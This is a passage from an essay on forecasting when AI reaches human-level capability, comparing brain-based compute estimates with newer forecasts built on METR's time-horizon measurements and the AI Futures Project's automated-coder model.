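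Computation is a better basis for comparison than watts. AI systems have improved fairly steadily as developers gave them more computation, and more electricity has helped mainly by powering more computation.

Yudkowsky answers that a lot of computing is useless if the design can't turn it into intelligence. In 2021 he suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Alexander writes that the trends have mostly held since then and that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* says more has changed, because models now improve by doing more computation while they answer. Alexander credits Yudkowsky with correctly expecting AI before the 2050s. Yudkowsky had argued that researchers would look for something faster if deep learning would take that long.

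I think the objection rules out deriving a precise date from the brain, but the reply still holds as a claim about hardware. Supercomputers passed 10^15 FLOP/s, the amount Carlsmith thought was probably enough for the brain's tasks, in 2008. The largest AI clusters should pass 10^21, which he thought was very likely enough, in about 2027. Over that period, the lack of a fast enough computer has gone from a reasonable explanation for why no system can do those tasks to a weak one. Training such a system could still take more computing than anyone has.

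### What forecasters use now

Most current forecasts start from what AI systems can already do. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon" by how long a human expert would take to do the tasks the model can complete. Cotra, who now works there, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her January forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

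The AI Futures Project uses time horizons to predict when the "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the group's Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions that a METR researcher has published a simpler version of the AI Futures Project's model. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) covers evidence including AI companies' revenue, METR's graph, AI's contribution to its own development, and its continuing trouble with running a business.

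The AI Futures Project's model still includes an estimate of how much effective compute an automated coder needs, but the group bases it on measured time horizons, whereas Cotra based hers on the brain. An automated coder also doesn't have to do everything a person can, so a forecast of when one will arrive isn't a forecast of when machines will match the whole brain.

The three brain figures still have uses. The event count is mainly useful for comparing brains and for working out how many signals an emulator must deliver each second, but it isn't enough on its own to forecast a date.

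Task-matching compute can help estimate how many human-level AIs a data centre could run, if someone develops the software. If each AI needs 10^15 FLOP/s, a data centre with 10^20 FLOP/s could run 100,000 of them. Carlsmith's full range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s gives between 1,000 and 10 million. That range is too wide for detailed planning, but even its low end is far more than one.

The amount of computing an emulation needs is the right figure for planning one, and it also affects how suddenly emulations could appear. Sandberg points out that if hardware is the last requirement to be met, emulations of smaller animals should give plenty of warning, and the first human emulation will be expensive. If neuroscience is last, the breakthrough could come after decades of little visible progress, when computers are already powerful enough to run many copies at once.
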